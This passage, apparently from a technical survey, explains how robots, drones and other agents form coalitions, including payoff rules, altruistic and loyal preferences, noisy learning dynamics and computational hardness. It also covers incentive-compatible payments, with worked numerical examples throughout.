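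The robots also needed far fewer moves than the theoretical limit. In three tests with 320 robots and five tasks, they settled after 1,295 to 1,380 moves. Jang and colleagues then took 160 robots with ten tasks and suddenly removed up to half of the robots or tasks, or added up to 50% more. The number of further moves was of the same order as the number of robots. In another test, up to 80% of the robots, chosen at random each time, were out of action at any moment. The robots took longer to settle but did not need more moves.

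### Tasks that need different skills

When a task needs different skills, a team's value depends on which robots are in it as well as how many. *Collaborative Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Through Iterative Clustering* (Martin, Butler and colleagues, 2026) describes a rescue in which a drone finds the victim and a ground vehicle brings them out. A drone alone achieves nothing, a drone and a vehicle together are worth 100, and a second drone raises this to 120. Under equal splitting, a drone gets 0 alone and 50 with a vehicle, so its preferences are not single-peaked-at-one. Dummy utilities for a crew of two don't solve the problem, because two drones could fill the crew but couldn't rescue anyone.

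Marginal-contribution payoffs don't get the rescue started either, since the first robot to arrive adds nothing. Martin and colleagues tested these payoffs in simulations with 50 robots of three types and 25 tasks. Teams had at most three members, and on some tasks each additional robot added more than the one before. Over 100 tests, the methods achieved these average percentages of the best solution that any of them found:

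| Method | After 0.1 seconds | After 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic game with marginal contributions | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Group-based auction | 0% | 96.0% |
| Simulated annealing | 82.7% | 97.8% |
| Clustering, guided by skills and distance | 95.2% | 99.6% |

The hedonic game settled almost at once and could not improve after that. Even its best run reached only 78.1%. Martin and colleagues' own method, clustering, repeatedly sorts the robots and tasks into new groups of at most six robots and three tasks and finds the best assignment within each group. Several robots can therefore change tasks at once, and the total never falls because robots always stay in the same group as their current task. But this method assigns robots directly instead of giving them preferences, and it requires knowing what every possible team would achieve.

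Designers can also build the skills each task requires into the preferences. *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (Karam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension called GRAPE-S, in which the designer specifies how many robots each task needs for each type of service. A further version, Pair-GRAPE-S, also considers coordinated task changes.

### Robots that affect each other differently

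The proof that a stable partition exists also requires robots to be interchangeable as teammates. Jang and colleagues report that robots that prefer smaller teams often reached a stable partition in their experiments even when the robots were not interchangeable, but this is not guaranteed. Suppose three robots have to share two equally good tasks. Robot 2 interferes with robot 1's sensors, robot 3 with robot 2's, and robot 1 with robot 3's. Each robot gets 2 from a task if the robot that interferes with it is elsewhere, 1 if that robot is there too, and 0 if idle. No robot gains from having more teammates. But either at least two robots share a task or one is idle, so some robot always gains by moving.

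Beaver (2025), in *A Global Games-Inspired Approach to Multi-Robot Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Teams*, lets robots differ in how well they do each task, but not in how they affect each other. Global games are a class of games in which players respond to a signal about a shared situation, and economists have used them to model bank runs. In Beaver's design, each task has a signal s between 0, when the task is close to failing, and 1, when it needs no attention. Robot i's payoff for doing it is

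u_i = 1 − n/γ − s − c_i,

where n is the number of robots on the task, γ is a number the designer chooses to set how many robots the task should attract, and c_i is the robot's cost, which is lower for a more capable robot. An idle robot gets 0. The payoff falls as n rises, so these preferences are single-peaked-at-one.

Idle robots choose tasks at random, with probabilities that make the expected payoff of joining equal to that of staying idle, instead of moving until nobody wants to switch. If γ is 10, s is 0.3 and costs are zero, joining breaks even when seven robots are on the task. If two are already there and ten are idle, each idle robot joins with probability ½, bringing the expected total to seven. If costs differ, only the idle robots with the lowest cost for the task consider joining, so the most capable go first. When they just break even, less capable robots would lose by joining.

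This method needs very little communication, but the number of robots that join is right only on average. In the example, exactly five robots join only about a quarter of the time. Robots that have joined stay on the task for a while, so they cannot immediately correct a team of the wrong size. Beaver calls the resulting assignment optimal in the sense that it is the game's equilibrium, but gives no bound on total value.

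Beaver tested the rule on a simulated colony where 12 robots collected energy and delivered cargo. Partway through each run, Beaver removed six randomly chosen robots. The colony ran out of energy in only one of 100 runs, and the robots delivered all the cargo in 91. Beaver attributes the nine incomplete deliveries to robots blocking each other, a fault of the collision-avoidance system. In a second test, four robots collected information from five sites, with costs based on their distance from each site. Only one site reached its storage limit, and only once. Neither test compares the rule with another method. The rule is also unsuitable for tasks that need several robots, because more teammates always make a task less attractive.

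Robots that differ from one another are easier to handle if each task needs only one robot. In *Distributed Task Allocation for Self-Interested Agents with Partially Unknown Rewards* (Mandal, Khajenejad and Martínez, 2023), each robot receives its own reward for a task minus the highest reward of any other robot that has chosen it. If a task is worth 10 to robot 1 and 7 to robot 2 and both choose it, robot 1 gets 3 and robot 2 gets −3, so robot 2 withdraws. The optimal allocation is always an equilibrium, and it is the only one if every task has a single best robot. This works partly because a robot can take any number of tasks, so doing one never keeps it from doing another.

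Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous AAV Logistics Task Allocation*, also let agents take several tasks, but their delivery drones can share heavy loads. The drones differ in speed, range and capacity. A drone can belong to several teams at once, so the game is not strictly hedonic. It still has an exact potential, so the drones reach a stable outcome. Instead of using fixed rules, Zhou and colleagues trained a neural network to suggest which tasks a drone should consider. In a simulation with 32 drones and 80 tasks, the total cost was 39.76% lower than with a method that used fixed rules.

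Karam and colleagues propose a rule for when one existing team should give a robot to another. They adapt Hamilton's rule from biology, which predicts that an animal will help a relative if the benefit to the relative, weighted by how closely the two are related, exceeds what the animal itself loses. They replace relatedness with the importance of the teams' missions. A robot's value to each team is multiplied by the importance of that team's mission, and the robot may move if the result is greater for the new team than for the old one. Robots that maximized their own marginal contributions, weighted in this way, would make the same moves.

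An earlier paper, *Resource Allocation with Multi-Team Collaboration Based on Hamilton's Rule* (2025), applied the rule to identical robots. Karam and colleagues explain that transfers under the rule lead to the best allocation if each additional robot adds no more value than the one before. When the robots differ, this guarantee no longer holds, and finding the best allocation is NP-hard.

Two transfers that would each raise the total value on their own can lower it if both happen. Suppose a team fighting a fire needs one robot with a heat sensor, which would add 10. Two other teams each have such a robot, worth 6 to its current team. Either transfer alone would raise the total by 4, but if both robots move, the second adds nothing to the fire team and the total ends up 2 lower than it was before either moved.

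Karam and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the best joint transfers, which they calculated exactly for small cases. The network selects only from moves that pass Hamilton's rule, but the moves it combines may not raise the total. In five physical trials with 15 robots, teams that used the network brought a simulated fire under control every time, while fixed teams succeeded twice. The trials show that moving robots between teams can help, but not that this rule is better than other ways of choosing the moves.

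## Preferences that count the welfare of other members

Hamilton's rule compares what a robot's old team would lose with what its new team would gain. In other designs, agents also consider others when ranking coalitions. They may care about everyone their move affects, only about their friends, or only about whoever is worst off. Each move is guaranteed to raise total value only if agents care about everyone it affects.

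### Selfish, Pareto and altruistic orders

Engineers who work on coalitions of drones, sensors or wireless devices call a rule for comparing coalitions a "preference order". Under the selfish order, an agent moves whenever its own payoff rises. *Game-theoretic Distributed Learning Approach for Heterogeneous-cost Task Allocation with Budget Constraints* (2024) defines the Pareto order, under which a move must benefit every agent in both the old coalition and the new one. *Coalition Formation Game for Delay Reduction in Instantly Decodable Network Coding* (2019) describes a weaker version that protects only the members of the coalition the agent joins. Under the altruistic order, an agent moves if the combined value of the two coalitions rises, even if the agent loses.

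Three moves from earlier examples show how the orders differ when coalitions split their value equally. The Pareto column uses the stricter version.

| Move | Mover's payoff | Combined value | Selfish | Pareto | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The follower joins the producer of 10 | 0 → 4 | 10 → 8 | Yes | No | No |
| Worker 2 leaves worker 1 for worker 3, who is alone | 250 → 400 | 500 → 800 | Yes | No | Yes |
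| A vehicle leaves a shared target for an empty one | 37.5 → 30 | 75 → 80 | No | No | Yes |

The Pareto order blocks two moves that would raise the total, but blocking one of them makes a higher total possible later. If worker 2 stays with worker 1, workers 3 and 4 can form the second pair and bring the total to 1,000. Under the altruistic order, worker 2 can leave for an immediate gain of 300, but then no single move can raise the total above 800.

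Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Coalition Formation for Heterogeneous Federated Learning Enabled Channel Estimation*, use an altruistic order to group wireless devices. The devices in each group jointly train a model that estimates how the signal changes on its way from the base stations. Qi and colleagues prove that some stable partition minimizes the total estimation error at least locally. In simulations, their system improved accuracy by 20% and cut the devices' computation by 16% compared with the benchmarks. At one typical noise level, accuracy was about 2.5% lower when each device chose its own group than when groups were chosen centrally. The system also gave weaker devices smaller models, which accounts for the saving in computation, so these figures don't measure the contribution of the altruistic order alone.

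### Why the altruistic test compares marginal contributions

Under the altruistic order, agent i leaves coalition S for coalition T if

v(S without i) + v(T with i) > v(S) + v(T).

Rearranging this, as in the proof for the marginal-contribution rule, gives

v(T with i) − v(T) > v(S) − v(S without i).

An altruistic agent therefore makes exactly the same moves as one whose payoff is its marginal contribution, with the same guarantees and failures.

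Both forms of the test appear in the engineering literature. In *Federated Digital Twin Construction via Distributed Sensing* (2025), a sensor moves from one coalition to another only if the two coalitions' combined utility rises. It may also leave a coalition if that coalition's utility doesn't fall. Total utility therefore never falls, and the process stops after finitely many moves. In *A Task-Driven Multi-UAV Coalition Formation Mechanism* (2024), drones compare coalitions by "marginal utility", and the paper proves that a Nash equilibrium exists.

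The altruistic order is hedonic even though it counts agents outside the mover's new coalition, because each side of the second inequality depends only on a single coalition that contains the mover.

The test has to include the value of the coalition left behind. If agents preferred whichever coalition had the higher value, the follower would join the producer of 10, because 8 is more than 0. The producer would then leave, because 10 is more than 8, and these two moves would repeat forever.

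### Caring about friends

An agent may care about some members and not others. Kerkmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Altruistic Hedonic Games*, study a network in which any two people are either friends or "enemies", which just means that they are not friends. With n people in total, person i's own value for a coalition S is

val_i(S) = n × (number of i's friends in S) − (number of i's enemies in S).

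One more friend thus outweighs any number of enemies. Kerkmann and colleagues define three forms of altruism. Let avg_i(S) be the average own value of i's friends in S, and let M be a large number, at least n⁴.

| Form | Payoff of person i in S |
|---|---|
| Selfish first | M × val_i(S) + avg_i(S) |
| Equal treatment | Average own value of i and i's friends in S |
| Altruistic treatment | val_i(S) + M × avg_i(S) |

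Because M is so large, selfish-first agents use their friends' values only to break ties, while agents with altruistic treatment use their own value only to break ties. Each form also has a version that replaces the average with the minimum, to model people whose happiness depends on that of their least happy friend.

A network from Rothe and Schlotter (2025), in *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games*, shows how much the choice matters. A, B and C are all friends with each other. D is friends with B and C, and E is friends only with D. These are some of D's options:

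| Coalition | D's own value | Average of D's friends | Average of D and friends | Minimum of D and friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D, E | 15 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| A, B, C, D | 9 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| B, C, D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All five | 14 | 10 | 11 | 2 |

If D is selfish first, D's favourite coalition is {B, C, D, E}. Under altruistic treatment, or equal treatment based on averages, it is {A, B, C, D}. Under equal treatment based on the minimum, it is {B, C, D}. Oddly, only a selfish-first D wants to include E. The other forms count only friends in the same coalition, so D can raise the average or the minimum by leaving out an unhappy friend.

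Kerkmann and colleagues prove that a Nash stable partition exists for any mixture of these preferences. In this partition, everyone who has a friend joins one large coalition, and everyone else stays alone. Members of the large coalition have positive payoffs and would get at most 0 by moving.

This partition can be very inefficient, measured by the sum of everyone's own values. Suppose 100 people form fifty pairs of friends. If all 100 are in one coalition, each person has one friend and 98 enemies, for a value of 2, and the total is 200. In fifty pairs, each person's value would be 100 and the total 10,000. Altruism doesn't lead anyone to leave the large coalition, because a person who left alone would lose their only friend.

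Selfish-first preferences also guarantee a core stable partition, in which each coalition consists of everyone connected by a chain of friendships. Anyone who joined a breakaway group would want all their friends to join, those friends would want theirs, and so on until their whole coalition had joined.

Under the other two forms, this partition may not be core stable. If a group can also leave when some members gain and none lose, there may be no stable partition. Kerkmann and colleagues show this for the minimum-based versions, using two trios of friends that have one member in common. The other two members of each trio want a group of just their own trio, and the shared member is equally happy with either, so one trio can always leave to form its own group.

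Kerkmann and colleagues proved that even checking whether a given partition is core stable is coNP-complete for selfish-first preferences, so no fast algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. Rothe and Schlotter proved the same for the other forms, with both averages and minimums. They constructed games in which finding a breakaway group amounts to finding a given number of people in a network who are all linked to each other, which is a standard hard problem.

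### When concern for friends lowers the total

In Rothe and Schlotter's network, the group of five has the highest total, 52. It is core stable if everyone is selfish first. With equal treatment based on the minimum, however, A, B, C and D all gain by leaving without E. For A, B and C, the lowest value they take into account rises from 8 to 9, and for D it rises from 2 to 9. The total falls to 48, because E is now alone. Other groups can then break away too, and only two partitions are core stable:

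| Partition | Total |
|---|---|
| {A,B,C}, {D,E} | 40 |
| {B,C,D}, {A}, {E} | 30 |

Concern for friends can also raise the total. In one of Kerkmann and colleagues' examples, three people are all friends with each other, and one of them is also friends with the first person in a chain of five others. If all eight are selfish first, they can stay together with a total of 88. With equal or altruistic treatment, the three friends leave, and the total rises to 100 if the other five stay together. The one with a friend in the chain gives up that friend so that the other two have fewer enemies in their group.

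Both results also occur outside these networks. Kerkmann and colleagues cite research on congestion games in which altruism makes equilibria less efficient, and on another class of games in which it does not.

### Loyalty

Bullinger and Kober, in *Loyalty in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (2021), apply the minimum to any hedonic game with numerical payoffs. An agent is loyal to everyone with whom it would have a positive payoff as a pair. Its new payoff is

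u_i^loyal(S) = the lowest u_j(S) among i and the members of S to whom i is loyal.

In a network of friends, this is equal treatment based on the minimum.

The new payoffs define another hedonic game, so a designer can apply the rule again. Suppose A, B and C are in the same coalition, A is loyal to B, and B is loyal to C. The first round makes A care about B, and the second makes A also care about C. After k rounds, each agent's payoff is the lowest original payoff among the coalition members who are at most k loyalty links away, including the agent itself.

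Bullinger and Kober show that when loyalty is mutual, the payoffs stop changing after at most n rounds. Agents connected by a chain of loyalty within a coalition then all have the payoff of the worst-off agent among them. Loyalty changes how agents rank coalitions, but it does not change the lowest payoff in a given partition.

In this limit, there is always a core stable partition that is also Pareto optimal under the new payoffs. The proof assumes that no agent benefits from members outside its chain of loyalty. Since connected members all have the same payoff, the coalition with the highest payoff can form first, and nobody in it will want to leave, just as under equal splitting.

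Stopping earlier can remove the guarantee. For any fixed number of rounds, Bullinger and Kober construct a game with no core stable partition, even though any two agents value each other equally. They leave open whether this can happen in networks of friends.

Loyalty also makes choices harder to compute. In a network of friends, a selfish agent's best coalition consists of all its friends and nobody else. After even one round of loyalty, finding an agent's best coalition is NP-hard. In the limit of repeated rounds, a core stable partition always exists, but finding one is also NP-hard.

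### When helping the worst-off is expensive

Under equal splitting, the members of each coalition already have equal payoffs, so taking the minimum under loyalty does not change the four workers' preferences. Workers 2 and 3 still leave their partners, and 800 is still the only core stable total.

In other games, loyalty makes the outcome much worse. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 get 9, 500 and 500 as a trio. Agents 1 and 2 would get 10 each as a pair, any other pair would get 5 each, and a lone agent gets 0. Without loyalty, the trio is core stable because agent 2 would not give up 500 for 10. With loyalty, everyone's payoff in the trio is 9, the lowest of the three, so agents 1 and 2 leave to get 10. The total of the original payoffs falls from 1,009 to 20, and only agent 1's rises, from 9 to 10.

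Loyal agents can even miss improvements that would harm nobody. Bullinger and Kober give an example with 14 agents and two rounds of loyalty. They choose the partition that is best for the worst-off agent, then for the second worst-off, and so on, according to the loyal payoffs. Under the original payoffs, another partition would make four agents better off and nobody worse off.

### Friends in other coalitions

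In the earlier example, D can abandon E because D stops counting E's value once they are in different coalitions. Kerkmann and Rothe, in *Altruism in Coalition Formation Games* (2020), call this exclusion of some friends a major disadvantage of hedonic games, and they let agents care about friends in any coalition. D would then refuse to leave E on its own, because E's value would fall from 2 to 0. But D and E would still leave the group of five as a pair. Each would then have a value of 5, so the lowest value that D takes into account would rise from 2 to 5, while the total value would fall from 52 to 40.

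The game is also no longer hedonic. If D and E are in different coalitions, D's payoff can change when a stranger joins E's coalition, even though D's own coalition stays the same. D therefore has to know how the rest of the network is arranged, and stability results for hedonic games no longer apply automatically.

When agents move one at a time, a designer can avoid this problem by having each agent care about the sum of its own and its friends' payoffs. When an agent moves, payoffs outside its old and new coalitions stay the same and cancel out, as in the altruistic test, so the agent only has to compare how much its presence adds to the sum in each of those two coalitions. A minimum can't be split up this way, because helping one friend matters only if no other friend is worse off than that friend.

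## Reaching a better stable partition when several exist

Marginal-contribution pay makes the optimum stable, but it can leave worse partitions stable too. The four workers, for example, can get stuck at a total of 800 instead of 1,000. A designer can try to help them reach the optimum by adding random mistakes, choosing the starting partition, or changing which moves and coalitions are possible.

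### Random mistakes

Log-linear learning is a rule under which agents usually choose options with higher payoffs but sometimes choose worse ones. In each round, one randomly selected agent reconsiders its choice while the others keep theirs. It picks each option with probability proportional to exp(u/T), where u is its payoff from that option and T sets the amount of noise. If T is 50, an option with a payoff 100 higher than another's is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely to be picked. As T approaches zero, the agent almost always picks its best option.

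Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, describe what happens if the game has an exact potential Φ. In the long run, the agents spend time in each arrangement in proportion to

exp(Φ/T).

An agent has the same options when switching from arrangement x to arrangement y as when switching back, so the first switch is exp([u(y) − u(x)]/T) times as likely as the second. With an exact potential, this ratio equals exp([Φ(y) − Φ(x)]/T). If the agents already spend time in each arrangement in proportion to exp(Φ/T), they switch equally often in both directions, and those proportions don't change.

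Suppose each of the four workers chooses one of four group labels, and workers with the same label form a coalition. With marginal-contribution pay, Φ is the total value. At T = 50, a labelling that produces the optimum is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as one that produces the 800 partition. But the optimum has two coalitions, so 4 × 3 = 12 labellings produce it, while the 800 partition has three coalitions, so 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 labellings produce it. This halves the odds to about 27 to 1. Overall, the workers spend about 95% of their time at the optimum.

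Unused labels make the noise less effective. With ten labels, the optimum can be labelled in 90 ways and the 800 partition in 720, so the odds fall to about 7 to 1.

Noise also leads agents to the partition with the highest potential, which may not have the highest total value. In the earlier Shapley-value example, for instance, log-linear learning slightly favours the assignment in which both agents choose the same task.

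### How long the mistakes take to help

To leave the 800 partition, worker 2 or worker 3 first has to accept 500 instead of 800. At T = 50, worker 2 leaves worker 3 for worker 1 in only about one in 400 of its turns when worker 1 is alone. Workers 3 and 4 then have to pair up before worker 2 goes back. Less noise makes the optimum more likely in the long run but also makes this first step rarer:

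| T | Long-run odds of the optimum against the 800 partition | Average rounds to get from the 800 partition to the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 to 1 | About 90 |
| 50 | 27 to 1 | About 1,800 |
| 25 | 1,490 to 1 | About 710,000 |

Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012), in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, show that this problem is general. In some potential games, the time needed to approach the long-run distribution grows exponentially as T falls. If every agent has one option that is best whatever the others do, this time has an upper bound that doesn't depend on T, but the bound can still grow exponentially with the number of agents.

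Maddux and colleagues give the first bound on the waiting time that holds for all potential games. The bound grows only polynomially as the designer asks for a result closer to the maximum potential, but exponentially with the number of agents. Some exponential growth is unavoidable in general, because even finding a nearly maximal potential is hard. If the agents are interchangeable, as in a swarm of identical robots, and the number of options is fixed, the bound grows only polynomially with the number of agents.

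The general bound is very conservative. For the four workers at noise level T = 27, it guarantees an expected total of about 950 only after roughly 10^69 rounds, but workers who start in the 800 partition reach the optimum after about 280,000 rounds on average.

Robots can follow this rule because a designer can program them to accept a lower payoff occasionally. Each robot normally must know its payoff from every option, but Maddux and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a version that compares only two options per round. People are less likely to follow the rule, since worker 2 would have to give up 300 with no assurance that workers 3 and 4 will respond. The mistakes also continue after the agents reach the optimum, unless the designer gradually lowers T.

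### Starting from a good partition

A designer can instead compute a good partition, put the agents in it and let them improve it. With marginal-contribution pay, a move by a single agent never lowers the total, so the final total is at least as high as the starting one. The designer still has to choose the starting partition carefully, because forming the most valuable pair first would put the four workers straight into the 800 partition.

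Under pairwise payments, agents can leave even an optimal starting partition for a worse one, as in Hasan's three-agent example. Hasan therefore looks for a starting partition with high potential.

He finds one by treating the problem as correlation clustering, which groups similar items and separates dissimilar ones. A partition's agreement score is the sum of the positive pair values inside coalitions plus the absolute values of the negative pair values between coalitions. Let C be the sum of the absolute values of all negative pair values. The score always equals Φ + C, so the partition with the best score also has the highest potential. A designer can use existing clustering algorithms, some of which guarantee at least a fraction α of the best score.

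Let O be an optimal partition and R(O) the amount that the coordinator would keep in it. If the payments are budget feasible, the agents end up with a total value of at least

α × (optimal total) − α × R(O) − 2(1 − α) × C.

The proof has three steps:

1. The starting score is at least α times the best score, and the agents' moves can only raise it. Since the score is Φ + C, the final potential is at least α times the highest potential, minus (1 − α)C.
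2. As before, the budget ensures that the total value is at least twice the final potential.
3. The highest potential is at least Φ(O), and 2Φ(O) is the optimal total minus R(O). Substituting this gives the bound.

The argument applies before the first move and after every move, so a designer who stops the process early keeps the guarantee on value and loses only stability.

The two pairs that dislike each other meet the bound exactly. Two pair values are 10 each and the other four are −4 each, so C is 16. The optimal partition scores 36, and the group of four scores 20, which is 5/9 of that. The coordinator keeps nothing, so the bound is 5/9 × 40 − 2 × 4/9 × 16 = 8, which is what the group of four produces. An algorithm that guarantees only 5/9 of the best score could start the agents in the group of four, and none of them would leave.

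Large penalties weaken the guarantee. The budget-feasible pair values given earlier for the four workers include two of −700, and C is 1,401. An algorithm with α = 0.9 would guarantee a total of only about 620. To rule out the partition with a total of 800, α would have to exceed 0.947.

The guarantee is also of little use for Hasan's experiment. On the three seeds where training alone was optimal, the coordinator kept the entire total, so the bound was zero or less. A simple greedy algorithm found the highest potential on all five seeds, but this was an easy test because there were only four participants.

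### Joint moves and consent

Agents can escape some poor partitions if several of them move at once, but whether this is safe depends on who may move together. *Forming k coalitions and facilitating relationships in social networks* (Sless, Hazon and colleagues, 2018) studies an organiser who must divide people into exactly k groups, one for each task. People's payoffs come from symmetric pair values.

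Sless and colleagues prove that in an optimal partition, members of one group can't all gain by moving together into another. If they all gained, their pair values with the new group would add up to more than their pair values with the people they left behind. The pair values among the movers would stay the same, so the total would rise, and the original partition could not have been optimal.

By the same calculation, any such move from a worse partition raises the total. The same holds when members of one coalition leave together to form a new one, as agents 1 and 2 can do when the two pairs that dislike each other are stuck in one group. A designer who uses symmetric pairwise payments that balance the budget can therefore safely allow joint moves out of a single coalition. Joint moves by agents from different coalitions are not safe, as when workers 2 and 3 leave their partners to form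 a pair.

Another approach is to judge joint moves by their effect on social welfare. *Stable partitions in coalitional games* calls a partition stable if no group can make an allowed rearrangement that raises social welfare, but does not specify which rearrangements are allowed. If all agents together can rearrange themselves in any way, only an optimal partition is stable. If they can only merge two coalitions or split one, the 800 partition is stable again, because any merger or split lowers social welfare.

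Allowing more agents to move together also gives the designer more moves to check. With 100 robots and ten tasks, there are 900 possible single-robot moves and about 401,000 possible two-robot moves.

Requiring consent to enter a coalition only rules out moves, so it can't remove a poor Nash stable partition. It doesn't ensure that agents settle quickly either. *Individually Stable Dynamics in Coalition Formation over Graphs* (2024) considers agents connected in a network. For one class of preferences, n agents settle within 2n² moves if the network is a line (800 moves for 20 agents), but they can take exponentially many if it is a tree. The paper conjectures that agents who always make their best move would settle much faster.

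Requiring consent to leave has a stronger effect on speed. With symmetric pair values, Gairing and Savani show that agents settle after at most two moves each if any member of the old coalition can veto a departure and no agent joins others unless it likes at least one of them. An agent that joins someone it likes can never leave, because that partner would object.

Majority votes can also lead to a stable partition quickly. Suppose a move needs the support of at least half of the members with an opinion in each of the two coalitions, and a strict majority of them in at least one. Each move then raises the number of positive pairs inside coalitions minus the number of negative ones. With 20 agents there are at most 190 pairs, so this difference lies between −190 and 190 and can rise at most 380 times.

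These results depend on symmetry. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* studies agents who may value each other differently and need the consent of both coalitions to move from one to the other. If all agents start alone, they can reach a stable partition in a number of moves proportional to the number of agents. But other sequences of moves can be exponentially long, and the paper leaves open how to find the short ones efficiently.

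### Changing who can work together

A designer can also make the poor partition impossible. If workers 2 and 3 are forbidden to work together, the optimum is the only Nash stable partition under marginal-contribution pay. But the designer must know which pair to forbid, and the ban would do harm if workers 1 and 4 later became unavailable.

Limits on the size or number of coalitions require less knowledge. If coalitions can have at most two members, the two pairs that dislike each other can't get stuck in a group of four, so only the optimum is Nash stable. But a limit can also create a new inefficient stable partition. If the four workers must form exactly two groups, the 800 partition is no longer possible, but {2,3}, {1,4}, with a total of 798, becomes stable because workers 1 and 4 can't separate.

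Limits on coalition size can affect whether a stable partition exists. In *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025) determine which limits guarantee a stable partition for four stability notions. They separately consider the case where an agent may not leave a coalition if that would make it too small.

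The organiser studied by Sless and colleagues can, for a fixed cost, introduce two people who don't know each other, for example through a team-building exercise. Each then gets 1 from being in the same group as the other. An introduction therefore adds 2 to the total if the two people end up together, and is worthwhile only if they do and it costs less than 2.

The organiser has to choose the introductions and the groups at the same time. Suppose four people must form two groups, and each introduction costs 0.5. Persons 1 and 2 know each other and have a pair value of 1, persons 3 and 4 know each other and have a pair value of 3, and no other pair has met. Keeping the two existing pairs gives a total of 8. Introducing person 2 to persons 3 and 4 and grouping the three gives 10, or 9 after costs, but leaves person 1 alone.

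Sless and colleagues solve this problem in three steps:

1. Give every pair of strangers a temporary pair value of (2 − cost)/2. This is half the net benefit of an introduction, because the total counts each pair value twice.
2. Find the best division into k groups using these values.
3. Introduce all strangers who are in the same group.

This takes polynomial time if k is fixed and a small set of people accounts for all the negative pair values. The running time can still grow like n^(k²), which is about 10^27 for 50 people and four groups, so Sless and colleagues also propose a faster greedy method. They tested the exact method on small samples from real and artificial social networks. As the cost of an introduction rose, the gain shrank almost in proportion, but the organiser made nearly the same number of introductions at any cost between 0 and 2.

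The partition into k groups with the highest total value can be unstable when people from several groups can coordinate, although Sless and colleagues found no such case in the real networks they tested. They also prove that choosing introductions to make a particular partition stable is NP-hard.

### How fast agents can get there

None of these remedies avoids the problem's computational difficulty. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010), in *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, show that maximizing the sum of payoffs is NP-hard even if pair values are symmetric and never zero. They use the same link to correlation clustering as Hasan does.

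Finding any Nash stable partition, even a poor one, can also be hard. Gairing and Savani prove that this problem is PLS-complete for symmetric pair values. This means it is among the hardest problems in PLS, a class in which it is easy to check for an improving step but the number of steps may be enormous. Computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for PLS-complete problems. Since a computer could simulate the agents, their moves probably can't always lead quickly to a stable partition either. Hasan notes that the improvement phase after a good start can also take exponentially many moves.

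Gairing and Savani's proof adds two agents who strongly dislike each other but are equally attractive to everyone else. In any stable partition, these two are in different coalitions, and every other agent is with one of them. The other agents are then effectively choosing between two political parties according to whom they like and dislike, a problem already known to be PLS-complete. Requiring consent to enter a coalition doesn't make finding a stable partition easier in general.

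Limiting who can work together may not help either. *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication* (2016) considers coalitions whose members must be connected in a network. It proves that finding a Nash stable partition is still PLS-complete when the network is a star, in which one central agent is linked to all the others and there are no other links. At most one coalition in a star can have more than one member, because any such coalition must include the central agent.

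Agents can reach a reasonably good total much faster if they don't have to reach a stable partition. In the Fair Value games of Augustine and colleagues, companies pay workers their marginal contributions. If the worker with the most to gain always moves next, the workers reach at least (1 − ε)/2 of the optimum within about

(n/2) × ln(1/ε)

moves, from any starting point. Twenty workers therefore need at most 30 moves to reach 47.5% of the optimum.

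This works because large gains remain available while the total is low. The workers' possible gains add up to at least the optimal total minus twice the current total, so the worker with the most to gain can raise the total by at least 1/n of that difference. Each such move closes at least 2/n of the remaining gap between the total and half the optimum. The workers may keep moving for a long time after the total gets close to that level, but the total never falls. Someone has to compare all the workers' possible gains before each move. The guarantee also doesn't cover projects that produce nothing until several workers have joined.

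## Private information and unreliable preferences

The payoff rules so far take coalition values as an input, and their guarantees assume that agents act on their payoffs. The designer can't rely on the coalition values when agents know things the designer doesn't and gain by misreporting them. Agents also don't reliably act on their payoffs if they misjudge them or change their minds from one moment to the next, as language models often do.

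### How a false report pays

The earlier pair of data owners has a model that brings in 100, with running costs of 20 and members' costs of 15 and 25, which leaves a surplus of 40. The coordinator covers the members' costs and pays each a further 15. If the first member claims a cost of 25 instead of 15, the surplus appears to be 30, which still covers the two payments of 15, so the member gets 10 more than it should. This lie only takes money from the coordinator. But if both members overstate their costs by 21 each, the pair appears to lose 2, and a coordinator who believes them will give up the surplus of 40.

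Agents can also gain by lying when no money is involved. Flammini, Monaco and Zhang (2017), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Additively Separable Hedonic Games and Fractional Hedonic Games*, describe four agents in a circle who each like only the next one. A procedure that forms one pair at a time puts agent 4 with agent 1 and agent 2 with agent 3. Agent 1 likes only agent 2, so it gains nothing from this pairing. If agent 1 falsely claims to dislike agent 4, the procedure pairs 3 with 4 and then 1 with 2.

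### Groves payments

Groves payments remove the incentive to lie. The designer picks the partition with the highest total reported value and pays each agent the sum of the values that the other agents report for it. Each agent's payoff is then its own value plus the others' reported values, and an honest report leads the designer to maximize this sum. The designer can also subtract any amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own report without changing this incentive.

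With the two data owners, the usual version pays each owner the 80 that the model earns after running costs, minus the other owner's reported cost. The first gets 80 − 25 = 55 and the second gets 80 − 15 = 65. An owner's report affects only whether the pair forms, not how much that owner is paid if it does, and the owner wants the pair to form exactly when it is productive.

But the payments total 120, and the model earns only 80. If neither owner produces anything alone, each ends up with its marginal contribution of 40, so the deficit is the same as under the marginal-contribution rule. A fixed fee could recover the excess, but to set it, the designer would again have to know what the pair produces.

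### When only a fixed percentage works

Dizdar and Moldovanu (2016), in *On the Importance of Uniform Sharing Rules for Efficient Matching*, study markets in which employers and workers pair up. Each side has private attributes, and a pair's value depends on both partners' attributes. Everyone reports their attributes to a matchmaker, who chooses the pairs and can add payments before work starts. Dizdar and Moldovanu ask which ways of dividing a pair's value let the matchmaker find the best matching while making honesty each agent's best choice, as long as the others are honest.

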